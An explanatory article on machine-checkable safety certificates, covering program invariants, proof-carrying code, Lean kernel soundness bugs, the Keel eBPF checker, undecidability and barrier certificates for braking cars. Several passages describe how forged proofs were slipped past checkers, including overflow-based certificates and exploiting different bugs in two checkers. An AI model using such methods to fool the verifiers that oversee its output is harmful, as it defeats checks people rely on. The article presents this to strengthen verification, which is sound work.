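# Safety certificates for autonomous systems: what a machine-checked proof can and cannot guarantee

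## What does a machine-checkable safety certificate say?

A safety certificate is formal evidence that a system behaves acceptably, written so that a small computer program can check it. Computer scientists developed the idea for ordinary software, and researchers now apply it to robots, vehicles, aircraft and systems with neural networks. Many of these systems are autonomous, meaning their software makes decisions without human control. Luckcuck (2020) points out in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that such systems often work close to people, so a failure can injure or kill.

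"Formal" is used here as in Lamport (1977), *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, where a formal proof is detailed enough for a computer to check and an informal one convinces an intelligent and sceptical human. In a 1949 paper, Alan Turing sketched a way to prove programs correct, and Leroy (2021), in *Program logics, first lecture*, counts that paper and two from the 1960s as the start of the field. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart and required a separate proof for each command that if the incoming proposition is true when control enters, the outgoing one is true when control leaves. Induction on the number of commands executed then covers runs of any length. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, recast the method as rules for program text. His notation P{Q}R means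 that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes.

The claim in a safety certificate is that, if assumptions A hold, every behaviour of model M satisfies specification S. The assumptions are conditions that the proof takes as given, such as a minimum braking force. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and the proof is about this model. The specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours are acceptable. "Every" is meant literally. Løvengreen's *Properties of Concurrent Programs*, written for students, defines a property as holding for a program if and only if it holds for each of the program's executions, so a single bad run among billions makes the claim false. Proposals to certify general-purpose AI have the same structure, with a world model, a specification and a verifier.

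### A program that stays inside its memory

Take a short program that adds up temperature readings. The operating system has given it a block of 300 memory cells, numbered 0 to 299, and an incoming message supplies a number n, the count of readings to add. The program sets a counter i to 0. As long as i is less than n, it reads cell i, adds the value to a total and raises i by one. A read outside the block could expose another program's data or cause a crash, so the developer wants a certificate that no such read ever happens. Its parts are these:

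- **Specification:** whenever the program reads a cell, the cell's number lies between 0 and 299.
- **Model:** the values of i, n and the total, the current place in the program, and a rule for what each statement does to them. Whole numbers can grow without limit, and nothing except the program's own statements changes i or n.
- **Assumption:** n lies between 0 and 300 when the program starts.
- **Evidence:** the formula 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 300, which the developer claims is true each time the program reaches the test "is i less than n?"

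An invariant is a formula that stays true throughout every run. The checker, the program that accepts or rejects a certificate, must confirm three facts about this invariant. First, the formula is true at the start, because i is 0 and the assumption covers n. Second, if the formula is true and the test succeeds, then i is less than n, so raising i by one leaves it no greater than n. Third, the program reads a cell only after the test has succeeded, when i is less than n and n is at most 300, so i is at most 299. None of this depends on how often the loop runs or what the readings are.

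The simpler formula 0 ≤ i ≤ 300 is also true in every run, but the checker would have to reject it as evidence because it allows a state with i at 300 and n at 400, from which one more pass takes i to 301. Although no run reaches that state, this doesn't follow from the formula alone. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, calls a formula an inductive invariant if any single step from any state that satisfies it, including states no run can reach, leads to a state that also satisfies it. Most of the work in a proof of this kind is finding a formula strong enough to have that property.

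Suppose a message arrives with n equal to 400. The program reads cell 300 and continues past the end of the block. The certificate is still valid, because it assumed n was within the permitted range, but it doesn't protect the neighbouring memory. The developer could add a line that rejects any message with n outside that range. The checker would then confirm the range of n, and the claim would no longer need the assumption. Moving a condition from the assumptions into the proof is usually worth the effort when the program can test that condition, but a program can't test the friction of a road it hasn't reached.

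The model can also fail, because real counters have a fixed size. If i occupies one byte, it runs from 0 to 255, and on many machines adding one to 255 gives 0. If n is 300, the loop then never ends, although every read stays inside the block. If the machine instead treats the byte as a signed number, adding one to 127 gives −128, and the next read falls outside the block. In both cases the proof is valid, but it assumes arithmetic that differs from the machine's. Hoare listed three ways computers handle such overflows and warned that a proved property need not hold on a machine that violates the chosen axiom.

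The proof also assumes that nothing else changes n. On a computer that runs several processes at once, a second process might change n between the test and the read. Lamport extended Floyd's method to handle this by also requiring that every proposition attached to one process remain true after any step the other processes can take. In his example, one process fills a buffer with room for b messages while another empties it. The invariant is that the number of messages stays between zero and b, whatever order the two processes take their steps in. He observed that there are too many possible orders to test them all.

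### Safety and liveness

The same paper introduced two terms that software engineers still use. A safety property, such as staying inside the memory block, states that something bad never happens. A liveness property, such as eventually producing a total, states that something good eventually happens. The program with the one-byte unsigned counter has that safety property but not that liveness property. According to Lamport's retrospective, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later showed that every correctness property of individual executions combines one safety property and one liveness property.

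The technical sense of "safety" differs slightly from the everyday one. A car that never leaves its garage satisfies a specification that forbids collisions, so a certificate for that specification alone is no evidence that the car can drive. "The pacemaker will eventually deliver a pulse" is a matter of safety in the everyday sense, but technically it is a liveness property, because no finite recording can refute it. Engineers usually deal with such cases by adding a deadline. "The pacemaker will deliver a pulse within two seconds" is a safety property, because a finite recording can show a violation.

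Proofs of liveness need a measure of progress as well as an invariant. Floyd proved that programs terminate by attaching to them a quantity that decreases with every step and cannot decrease forever. In the summing program, n − i works because it drops by one on each pass and the loop stops when it reaches zero. On the machine with the one-byte counter, n − i drops from 300 to 45 and then jumps back to 300, so the termination proof fails at that jump.

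For a machine that moves, the same kind of argument covers positions and speeds instead of counters. The counterpart of an invariant is usually a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state whose zero level separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. If the function is a trained neural network and a verifier confirms that it has the required properties, it is called a neural certificate.

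### Why checking is easier than finding

The factor 193,707,721 proves that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is not prime. Multiplying it by 761,838,257,287 gives the larger number exactly, which anyone can confirm with a pencil. Finding that factor by trying odd numbers in turn would take nearly 97 million trials. Better search methods exist, but no publicly known method is practical on ordinary computers for a well-chosen number of 600 digits, while a computer can check the multiplication in a tiny fraction of a second.

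The factor can come from a lucky guess, a buggy program or a dishonest stranger, because the multiplication shows whether it is correct. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call such evidence a witness and argue that for complex tasks, only algorithms that supply a witness with each answer are satisfactory. They also say that the checker should be simple and that the user should be able to understand why the witness proves the answer.

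A standard example is the greatest common divisor. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18, and the witness is the pair 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The checker confirms this equation and checks that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, so none can be larger than 18. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) states the general pattern as an implication: if the input meets its precondition and the witness passes the check, the output is correct. Someone has to prove that implication once for each kind of problem, and the checker can then apply it to any number of answers.

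Finding a factor proves that a number is composite, but failing to find one does not prove that the number is prime, which requires a different kind of evidence. Similarly, failing to find an invariant does not show that a program is unsafe, and a rejected certificate may mean only that the evidence was defective. Showing that the summing program can misbehave without its range check requires a different witness, such as the message with n equal to 400.

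For decades, finding proofs took so much work that the method was not used for most software. Hoare expected in 1969 that proofs of nontrivial programs would not become common until much more powerful techniques arrived. Sullivan, in the preface to a textbook, argues that proof automation and AI assistance are now sharply reducing that work. This is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement. If he is right, most of the work saved is in producing the evidence, and someone still has to decide whether the specification is the right one and whether the model resembles the machine.

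### What has to be right for the claim to hold

A checker or verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim. A sound checker can still reject true claims, and practical checkers reject many that are submitted with inadequate evidence.

Small checkers can be unsound too. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, has built-in checkers, and Kurt Mehlhorn, one of its developers, used to say that programs so simple could be assumed correct. One of LEDA's harder algorithms pairs up as many nodes of a network as possible, where a link must join the two nodes in each pair. The algorithm's description and implementation fill 15 pages, while its checker takes only one. When Alkassar, Mehlhorn and colleagues set out to verify the checker formally, they discovered that it was wrong because it never tested whether the proposed pairs were links in the network.

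The checker is therefore part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what it appears to mean. Shao (2010), in *Certified Software*, lists four things that can still go wrong after a checker accepts a proof: the logic could be inconsistent, the checker could have a bug, the model of the machine might not match the hardware, and the specification might not capture how people or the physical world behave. Shao includes only the logic and the checker in his trusted base because the claim concerns only the formal machine model.

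That accounting is defensible for software on a stable, well-documented processor. It is much less useful for a vehicle, where the model has to cover tyres, sensors and other drivers. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world the "reality gap", and regards the operating environment as arguably the biggest challenge outside the system itself. For autonomous systems, the trusted base has to include the model and the specification, because an error in either can expose people to the harm the certificate was supposed to exclude. Luckcuck also draws the older distinction between verification (whether engineers have built a product correctly against its specification) and validation (whether they have built the right product), and a checker can settle only questions of verification.

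### Two meanings of "certification"

In aviation, medicine and other regulated industries, "certification" normally means an authority's decision that a product may be used. Researchers in programming languages use the word differently. In *Certified Programming with Dependent Types*, Chlipala explains that "certified" in his title refers to a certificate in the mathematical sense, a formal object proving that a program meets its specification, and has nothing to do with government rules. A product can have regulatory approval without a machine-checked proof, or the reverse. The clearest usage keeps "certificate" for the formal evidence and "regulatory approval" for the decision.

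A test result, by contrast, records what a system did on particular occasions. Its weakness, which McConnell and colleagues restate, is that nobody can try all inputs, so bugs slip through, as a fault in Intel's Pentium processor did. Unlike proofs, tests run on the real machine, so a single trial with n equal to 300 would have exposed the one-byte counter that the proof missed because it assumed idealised arithmetic.

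Some certificates are signed statements, such as the digital certificates that web browsers use to recognise websites. A signature identifies who vouches for a claim, and the claim is only as reliable as the signer is competent and honest. A factor of a large number can be checked by division, so it does not matter who sends it. Proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with its own proof, relies on the same property. A manufacturer's statement that it followed good development practice is closer to a signature than to a factor. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) argues that developers should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, because the claim then no longer depends on whether the practices work.

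Regulators weigh several kinds of evidence together. In some industries the manufacturer presents this evidence as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A certificate can support one part of that argument, but its assumptions need other evidence. For example, if a proof about a car assumes a minimum braking force, somebody must test the brakes.

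A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its engineers intend it to operate. The certificate covers this whole domain only if the proof's assumptions hold throughout it. If the proof assumes dry-road braking and the domain includes rain, the certificate doesn't cover driving in the rain, even though the checker accepted the proof. The designers can remove rain from the domain or prove a weaker guarantee for wet roads. They can also add a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether conditions such as road grip still meet the proof's assumptions and triggers a safe fallback when they don't.

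## How can a certificate be trusted when its producer is not?

Proof-carrying code began as a way to run network packet filters both safely and quickly. A monitoring program usually needs only a few of the packets that reach a computer, and the fastest place to select them is inside the operating system's kernel, the core program with access to all memory. A faulty or malicious filter there could corrupt the whole machine, so operating systems of the 1990s commonly interpreted filters one instruction at a time and checked every memory access, which was slow. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the filter's author send ordinary machine code with a proof that it is safe. The operating system checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed.

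### How proof-carrying code works

The host, here the operating system, first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a precondition (what the code may assume when the host calls it), a set of proof rules, and a procedure that turns machine code into a logical formula, the verification condition. If that formula is true, the code never breaks the policy. The producer computes the formula, proves it and sends the proof with the code. The host then computes the formula again from the code it received, because otherwise a dishonest producer could send a correct proof about some other program. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gives this reason for computing the formula on both sides.

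Necula and Lee's worked example is a table in which the operating system keeps two memory words for each user process, a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both of its own words, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The host puts the tag's address in register r0, and the data word is 8 bytes further on, at r0 + 8. The user's program adds one to the data word if it is writable:

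1. Put the address r0 + 8 in register r1.
2. Load the data word into r0.
3. Load the tag, at address r1 − 8, into r2.
4. Add one to r0.
5. If r2 is zero, skip the next instruction.
6. Write r0 to address r1.
7. Return.

The host's procedure works backwards. The return needs no proof. For the write in line 6, r1 must hold a writable address, but only if r2 is not zero, because otherwise the branch in line 5 skips the write. Line 4 changes the value to write but not the address, so the condition stays the same. Each of the two loads adds the requirement that its address be readable, and line 3 also replaces r2 in the condition with the contents of address r1 − 8. Line 1 then replaces r1 with r0 + 8. The resulting formula is that whenever the precondition holds, r0 + 8 and r0 + 8 − 8 are readable, and if the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is not zero, r0 + 8 is writable.

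The precondition already contains nearly all of this. The remaining step is to show that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0. Because the machine's arithmetic wraps around at 2^64, the proof rule for this step applies only if r0 holds a valid 64-bit value, which the precondition also supplies.

Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a typed language in which a proof is valid if the expression that encodes it has the right type. Their proof checker was about five pages of C code and took 1.4 milliseconds on this example.

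Suppose somebody tampers with the package on its way to the host. If they delete the branch in line 5, the formula changes to require that r0 + 8 be writable whatever the tag is. The enclosed proof doesn't prove the new formula, and no other proof can, because that formula doesn't follow from the precondition. If they alter the proof instead, it either breaks a rule at some step, ends in the wrong formula, or happens to be another valid proof, which does no harm.

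If someone changes line 4 to add two instead of one, the formula stays the same and the host accepts the package. The host's memory is as safe as before, but the user's data word now goes up by two. Proof-carrying code protects the host against everyone who handled the code, but it doesn't protect the code's author against changes that the policy permits. A digital signature would catch this change, but it wouldn't show that the program is safe.

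### The packet-filter experiment

The policy let packet filters read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. Filters could jump only forwards, so they would always finish. Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
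|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. What Necula and Lee called a toy theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof, thousands of times longer than it took to check one.

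They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets from a busy university network. Interpreted filters with run-time checks were about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. The proof-carrying filters also ran about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code itself. For the TCP filter, the time saved exceeded the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. At the network's average of 1,000 packets a second, that is about one second and half a minute, respectively.

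These programs suited the method well because they were tiny, had no loops and ran very often. Necula and Lee also tried a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop. The host checked its proof in 3.6 milliseconds, but Necula and Lee had to write the loop's invariant by hand, and they regarded invariants as the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

The host still has to trust its own policy. In a later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula mentions an implementation for Java with about 150 proof rules. A false rule could let a producer prove that unsafe code is safe. Foundational proof-carrying code, which Andrew Appel and others developed, removes the need to trust such rules by requiring the producer to prove everything from basic logic. This makes the proofs more detailed and the host's verifier smaller.

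### Proof assistants and their kernels

Proof assistants, the programs in which people write machine-checked proofs, also separate producing a proof from checking it. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a proof may come from a person, a search procedure or an AI system, and a small program called the kernel checks it. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, a 2026 paper that uses Lean to produce certificates, gives the kernel's size as about 5,000 lines of C++. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users need not trust the automation, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces.

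That argument depends on the kernel being correct, and in the summer of 2026 people found several ways to get invalid proofs past it. A soundness bug in a kernel lets someone prove "False", and *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) notes that any statement then follows. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found one such bug in July with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramana Kumar found another, in which the kernel failed to check some parts of a type definition, according to the notes for the next release six days later. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* recounts that Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report, but that a repository with a bogus result about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, had already passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

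*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemical paper, cites these bugs as evidence against the whole approach and attributes nanoda's failure to blind spots that the checkers share. But according to the release notes, nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, and Kumar's demonstration combined that bug with an unrelated one in nanoda. Unrelated bugs are in some ways worse than shared ones when the producer is untrusted. Two independent checkers are unlikely to make the same mistake about an honest producer's proof, but a dishonest producer can look for a different bug in each and exploit both in one file. Additional checkers still make the attack harder, since the attacker has to find a bug in each one. Lean's developers (2026) list kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and host a public site where anyone can submit another.

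The paper also objects that a user must trust the compiler and the operating system under the kernel. This is true of every computation, but Lean users can increase or reduce how much they have to trust. The command native_decide proves a statement by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that this extends the trusted base from the kernel to the entire compiler, and that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of "False".

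### Proof logs from solvers

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. If such a choice exists, the solver can print it and anyone can check it. If none exists, the solver needs to supply a log of the steps by which it reached a contradiction. For example, the conditions "a or b", "not a, or b" and "not b" cannot all hold. The first two imply that b is true whatever a is, and this contradicts the third. The log contains those two steps, and a checker only has to confirm that each one follows from earlier lines. The checker never has to search for a proof itself, though logs from industrial problems can be enormous.

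SMT solvers extend this to formulas about arithmetic, including the fixed-size arithmetic of real processors. Several tools pass the solvers' logs to a proof assistant, so that the solver, a large and heavily optimised program, no longer has to be trusted. *count-catcher* (2026) does the same for programs that count a formula's solutions. It turns their certificates into Lean theorems without assuming that the certificate file is correct, but it uses compiled evaluation for speed, so the result depends on Lean's compiler being correct.

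### Keel, a verified checker inside Linux

eBPF, a descendant of the packet-filter interpreter that Necula and Lee used for comparison, lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel. Before loading a program, Linux checks it with the eBPF verifier, which tracks the possible range of each register separately and therefore rejects some safe programs. For example, a program might store two records one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. If the first takes up u bytes, the program limits the second to 800 − u bytes, so it always fits. But the verifier tracks only that the second record's start and length each lie between 0 and 800. It adds the two upper limits, gets 1,600 and rejects the program.

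A system called BCF handles such cases with a certificate. The verifier writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and then writes outside the buffer. An SMT solver outside the kernel shows that no values satisfy the formula, and a checker inside the kernel examines the solver's log, which for this example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports 13 bugs in BCF's checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. The checker accepted certain steps without checking them. It also used a rule for comparing products that is correct for ordinary whole numbers but fails when a product is too large for its register. In signed 8-bit arithmetic 64 × 2 is −128, so the rule can lead to a false equation, and from one false equation a forger can derive anything. Cai and colleagues used this flaw to build a 13-step certificate that BCF's checker accepts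 for every formula, including formulas that are always true.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof in Lean. It covers every formula and every certificate, however malformed, and has three parts:

- Keel accepts a certificate only if no values satisfy the formula.
- Its C code never performs an operation that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array, and it releases all the memory it allocates.
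- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input, so a malicious certificate can't stall the machine.

The proof of the first part is an induction of the kind Floyd used, with the invariant that every conclusion so far follows from the formula. Cai and colleagues proved that each of the 50 kinds of step preserves this invariant, so if the last conclusion is "false", nothing can satisfy the formula. They found the error in the product rule when they tried to prove the rule and failed. They then proved that the C code accepts a certificate only if a simpler version written in Lean accepts it. That proof and the running-time proof together take about 65,000 lines, for 6,600 lines of C.

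Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, helped write both the checker and the proofs. Cai and colleagues set the theorems and rely on Lean, rather than the AI systems, to verify the proofs. This is the same arrangement as in proof-carrying code, but here the untrusted producer includes AI systems.

A checker that rejected everything would satisfy all three guarantees, so evidence that Keel is useful has to come from tests. On 1,588 program files from real projects, Linux loaded the same 1,226 and rejected the same 362 with Keel as with BCF's checker. Keel also accepted 16 valid certificates that BCF's checker rejects, and it was 1.3 times faster overall inside the kernel.

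Users still have to trust a fairly long list of things, including the eBPF verifier, which writes the formula. If the verifier leaves out a way for the program to go wrong, Keel will correctly check a proof of the wrong claim. Cai and colleagues also list their definitions of machine arithmetic and of the subset of C, their description of the Linux functions that Keel calls, the 268-line program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. Users must also trust Lean's kernel, since the theorems depend on it. With Keel, they no longer have to trust the 50 rules or the checker's code, which are the parts that an attacker could reach with a forged certificate.

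### What undecidability rules out

No sound checker can accept every safe program. For any program Q, one can build a new program that runs Q in a private area of memory and, if Q ever finishes, reads a cell outside its block. The new program is safe exactly if Q runs forever. If a sound checker accepted every safe program, one could find out whether Q finishes by running Q alongside the checker on the new program until either Q finished or the checker accepted. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can settle this question for every Q, so no such checker exists.

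Certificates don't remove the limit. If every safe program had a certificate, a computer could find it by trying every possible certificate in turn. So for any sound checker, some safe programs have no acceptable certificate. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) states the mismatch in its title. Safety is a claim about every step of a run, while provability is a claim that at least one proof exists.

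Turing's argument assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but 300 one-byte cells already have more than 10^700 possible contents. The limit on real machines is therefore the amount of computation required, which is no easier to get around in practice than the limit Turing proved.

However, the theorem applies to a checker that must handle any program, and engineers can choose which program to write. Necula and Lee acknowledged that finding safety proofs is undecidable in general, but their packet filters avoided the problem because they contained no loops. When the producer can't complete a proof, they can add a run-time check, as the developer of the summing program did by rejecting messages with n out of range. The drawback is that some safe programs have to be rewritten before anyone can certify them.

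### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a further limit, but the claim doesn't hold up. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Hasan lets x encode one interaction with an AI system (the input, the output and a policy) and writes P(x) for the claim that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that for any sound formal theory and all sufficiently large n, the theory can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

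Suppose the theory could prove statements of the form K(x) > n for arbitrarily large n. Then a program could search through the theory's proofs until it found one of these statements, and print its x. The program needs a fixed amount of text plus about log n bits to specify n, which for large n is far less than n bits. So x would have a description shorter than n bits, contradicting K(x) > n.

This is correct, but the difficulty lies entirely in proving K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that formal theories can't do this for large n, and the argument works equally well without P(x). Hasan nevertheless concludes, as a corollary, that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. Suppose the input is a long, noisy camera recording, the output is the command "stop", and the policy is that the output must be "stop". A checker can confirm compliance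 by reading one word, however complex the recording is. It can't prove that the recording has no shorter description, but safety doesn't require that proof. The same holds for any policy whose compliance can be calculated from the record, such as a minimum stopping distance, one of Hasan's examples.

A simple program can also be hard to prove safe. For example, a short program can search a formal theory for a contradiction and read outside its memory block if it finds one. This program is safe if the theory is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this program is safe.

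Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each individual output instead of relying on a fixed verifier. This is sensible engineering, and Necula and Lee did it for programs, but it does not avoid the claimed limit. Hasan defines verification as the existence of a proof that a fixed checker accepts, so the verifier in his theorem already receives a separate proof for each case. If a compliant output had no proof in the theory, no proof could be attached to it.

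## How is a certificate found for a machine that moves?

A program changes its state in separate steps, so a proof can deal with one step at a time, but a car's position and speed change continuously. Engineers describe such motion with differential equations, which give the rate of change of every quantity in every state. One could prove safety by examining explicit solutions to these equations, but nonlinear equations can rarely be solved explicitly, as Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues (2018) note in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems*. A computer can simulate the motion approximately, but each simulation covers only one of infinitely many starting states, and only for a limited time.

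In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way to prove that a system settles down without solving its equations. The method uses a function V of the system's state, which engineers now call a Lyapunov function. V is zero at the resting point, and everywhere else it is positive and decreases as the system moves. For example, if a system has a single quantity x whose rate of change is −x − x³, we can let V = x². By the chain rule, V changes at the rate 2x(−x − x³) = −2x² − 2x⁴, which is negative unless x is already zero. So x approaches zero from any starting value. Like the quantity n − i in the proof that the summing program terminates, V shows progress by decreasing, but V may approach zero forever without reaching it.

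### Barrier certificates

A Lyapunov function shows where a system ends up, but a car can come to rest at the right place after hitting something on the way. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, adapted the idea to safety. Their barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

1. B ≤ 0 in every state in which the system may start.
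2. B > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. B never increases along the dynamics. In every state, and for every disturbance the model allows, its rate of change is zero or negative.

Suppose the system starts in a permitted state and later reaches an unsafe one. Then B was at most zero at the start and positive at the end, so it increased somewhere in between, which the third condition rules out. The argument works for every path and any length of time because it uses only the path's two ends.

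Checking the third condition doesn't require a path either. The chain rule gives the rate of change of B directly from the differential equations, as it did for V. The result is a formula in the state and the disturbance, and the checker has to confirm that this formula is never positive. A gust of wind, for example, can enter the formula as a number between two limits, and the proof then covers gusts that change as fast as they like within those limits. (A later version of the method bounds the probability of harm from random disturbances, according to *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*.)

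One of Prajna and Jadbabaie's examples has two variables and a starting region that contains an unstable balance point, like the top of a hill where a ball could balance. Motions that start close enough to this point can stay near it for any length of time before leaving, so no calculation that stops after a fixed time can cover them all. Prajna and Jadbabaie found a barrier certificate of degree four that proves all these motions stay out of the unsafe region.

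Their main theorem is more permissive than the three conditions above. It allows B to increase except in states where B is exactly zero. The reasoning is that B has to pass through zero before a path can become unsafe. As stated, this theorem is false. Suppose x starts at −1 and increases at the constant rate 1, and the unsafe state is x = 1. The function B = x³ is negative at the start and positive at the unsafe state. Its rate of change is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only place where B is zero, so B satisfies the theorem's conditions. But x reaches the unsafe state after two seconds. Sogokon and colleagues' version requires B to be strictly decreasing wherever it is zero, which excludes this example. Prajna and Jadbabaie's search method also excludes it, because it imposes a stronger inequality than their theorem does.

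### A car that brakes for an obstacle

A car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. When it brakes, v falls at the rate b and d falls at the rate v. The unsafe states are those in which the car is still moving when d reaches zero, or has gone past that point. Consider the function

B = v² − 2bd.

While the car brakes, v² changes at the rate −2bv and −2bd changes at the rate +2bv. The two cancel, so B stays constant. If the car hits the obstacle, d = 0 and v > 0, so B is positive. All three conditions hold if B ≤ 0 when braking begins, which means d ≥ v²/(2b). At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with b = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop.

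If the machine brakes harder than the model assumes, v² falls faster and B decreases, which the third condition allows. So b only has to be the minimum braking deceleration. If braking is weaker than b, as it may be on a wet road, B increases and the certificate doesn't apply.

A car that always brakes is safe, but a useful car must also accelerate. Suppose the controller makes a decision every e seconds, and the car may accelerate at up to A between decisions. While the car accelerates, v² − 2bd increases, so this function can't serve as the certificate on its own. Systems that combine continuous motion with switches between modes are called hybrid systems. For these, Prajna and Jadbabaie allow a separate function for each mode. If the old mode's function is at or below zero when the system switches, the new mode's function must be too.

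For the driving mode, a suitable function is the value that v² − 2bd will have at the end of the cycle if the car accelerates at A until then. With s seconds of the cycle left, this is

(v + As)² − 2b(d − vs − As²/2).

The first bracket is the speed at the end of the cycle and the second is the remaining distance. If the car does accelerate at A, the forecast stays the same, and if it accelerates less, the forecast decreases. At the end of the cycle s is zero and the formula turns into v² − 2bd, so the switch back to braking is harmless. The remaining requirement is that the forecast be at most zero when the cycle begins, with s = e. Rearranging gives the distance the controller has to check before it lets the car accelerate:

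d ≥ (v + Ae)²/(2b) + ve + Ae²/2.

With v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and e = 0.1 s, the first term is 20.2²/10 = 40.804 metres, the second is 2 metres and the third is 0.01 metres. The total is 42.8 metres. If the distance is shorter, the controller has to brake.

At 42.5 metres, for instance, the car could still stop in time, but not if it accelerated for another tenth of a second first. It would then be going 20.2 m/s with 40.49 metres left, and would hit the obstacle at about 1.8 m/s even with full braking. A controller that checked only the 40-metre stopping distance would allow that acceleration.

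The certificate also assumes that the controller never misses a cycle, that the obstacle doesn't move towards the car, and that the car measures speed and distance exactly. Some of these assumptions are easy to weaken. For example, if the sensor can overstate the distance by up to half a metre, adding half a metre to the threshold compensates for the error.

### Searching with sums of squares

A person had to come up with the certificate v² − 2bd. Prajna and Jadbabaie automated this step for systems whose equations are polynomials. The user chooses a template, such as all degree-two polynomials in v and d, and a computer looks for coefficients that make the polynomial satisfy the three conditions.

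Each condition requires some polynomial to be non-negative, which is very hard to decide in general. The computer therefore tries to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, which is a stronger condition. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it can't be negative. Semidefinite programming, an efficient optimisation method, can find the squares and the unknown coefficients at the same time. The squares are a witness, like the factor of a large number, because a checker only has to multiply them out.

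Most conditions apply only in some region, which the user describes by an inequality g ≥ 0. To show that B is positive in the unsafe region, the computer looks for a sum of squares σ and a small positive number ε such that B − ε − σg is also a sum of squares. Where g ≥ 0, σg is at least zero, so B is at least ε.

This direct search works because the three conditions define a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two certificates is also a certificate. The more permissive condition, which restricts B only near its zero level, involves products of unknown coefficients, so the set it defines is no longer convex. For that condition, Prajna and Jadbabaie alternate, fixing one group of unknowns while they solve for the other. In an example with a controller that switches on and off, the first round proved safety for disturbances up to 0.005, the second up to 0.625 and the third up to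 1, the goal. The alternating search can stop improving before it reaches the best answer.

The search can miss a certificate that exists, because the template's degree may be too low or because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. In the related problem of proving stability, raising the degree can fail no matter how high it goes. In 2026, Jun Liu and Maxwell Fitzsimmons published a system of polynomial equations in only two variables that always settles down but has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

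Rounding is a more practical difficulty. Semidefinite solvers calculate with a limited number of digits, and a tiny error can make a certificate false. For the braking car, the function B = v² − cd changes at the rate (c − 10)v when b is 5, and rounding can put c slightly above or below 10. If the solver returns 10.0000001, B increases whenever the car moves, which violates the third condition. If it returns 9.9999999, the certificate is valid and requires less than a thousandth of a millimetre of extra distance.

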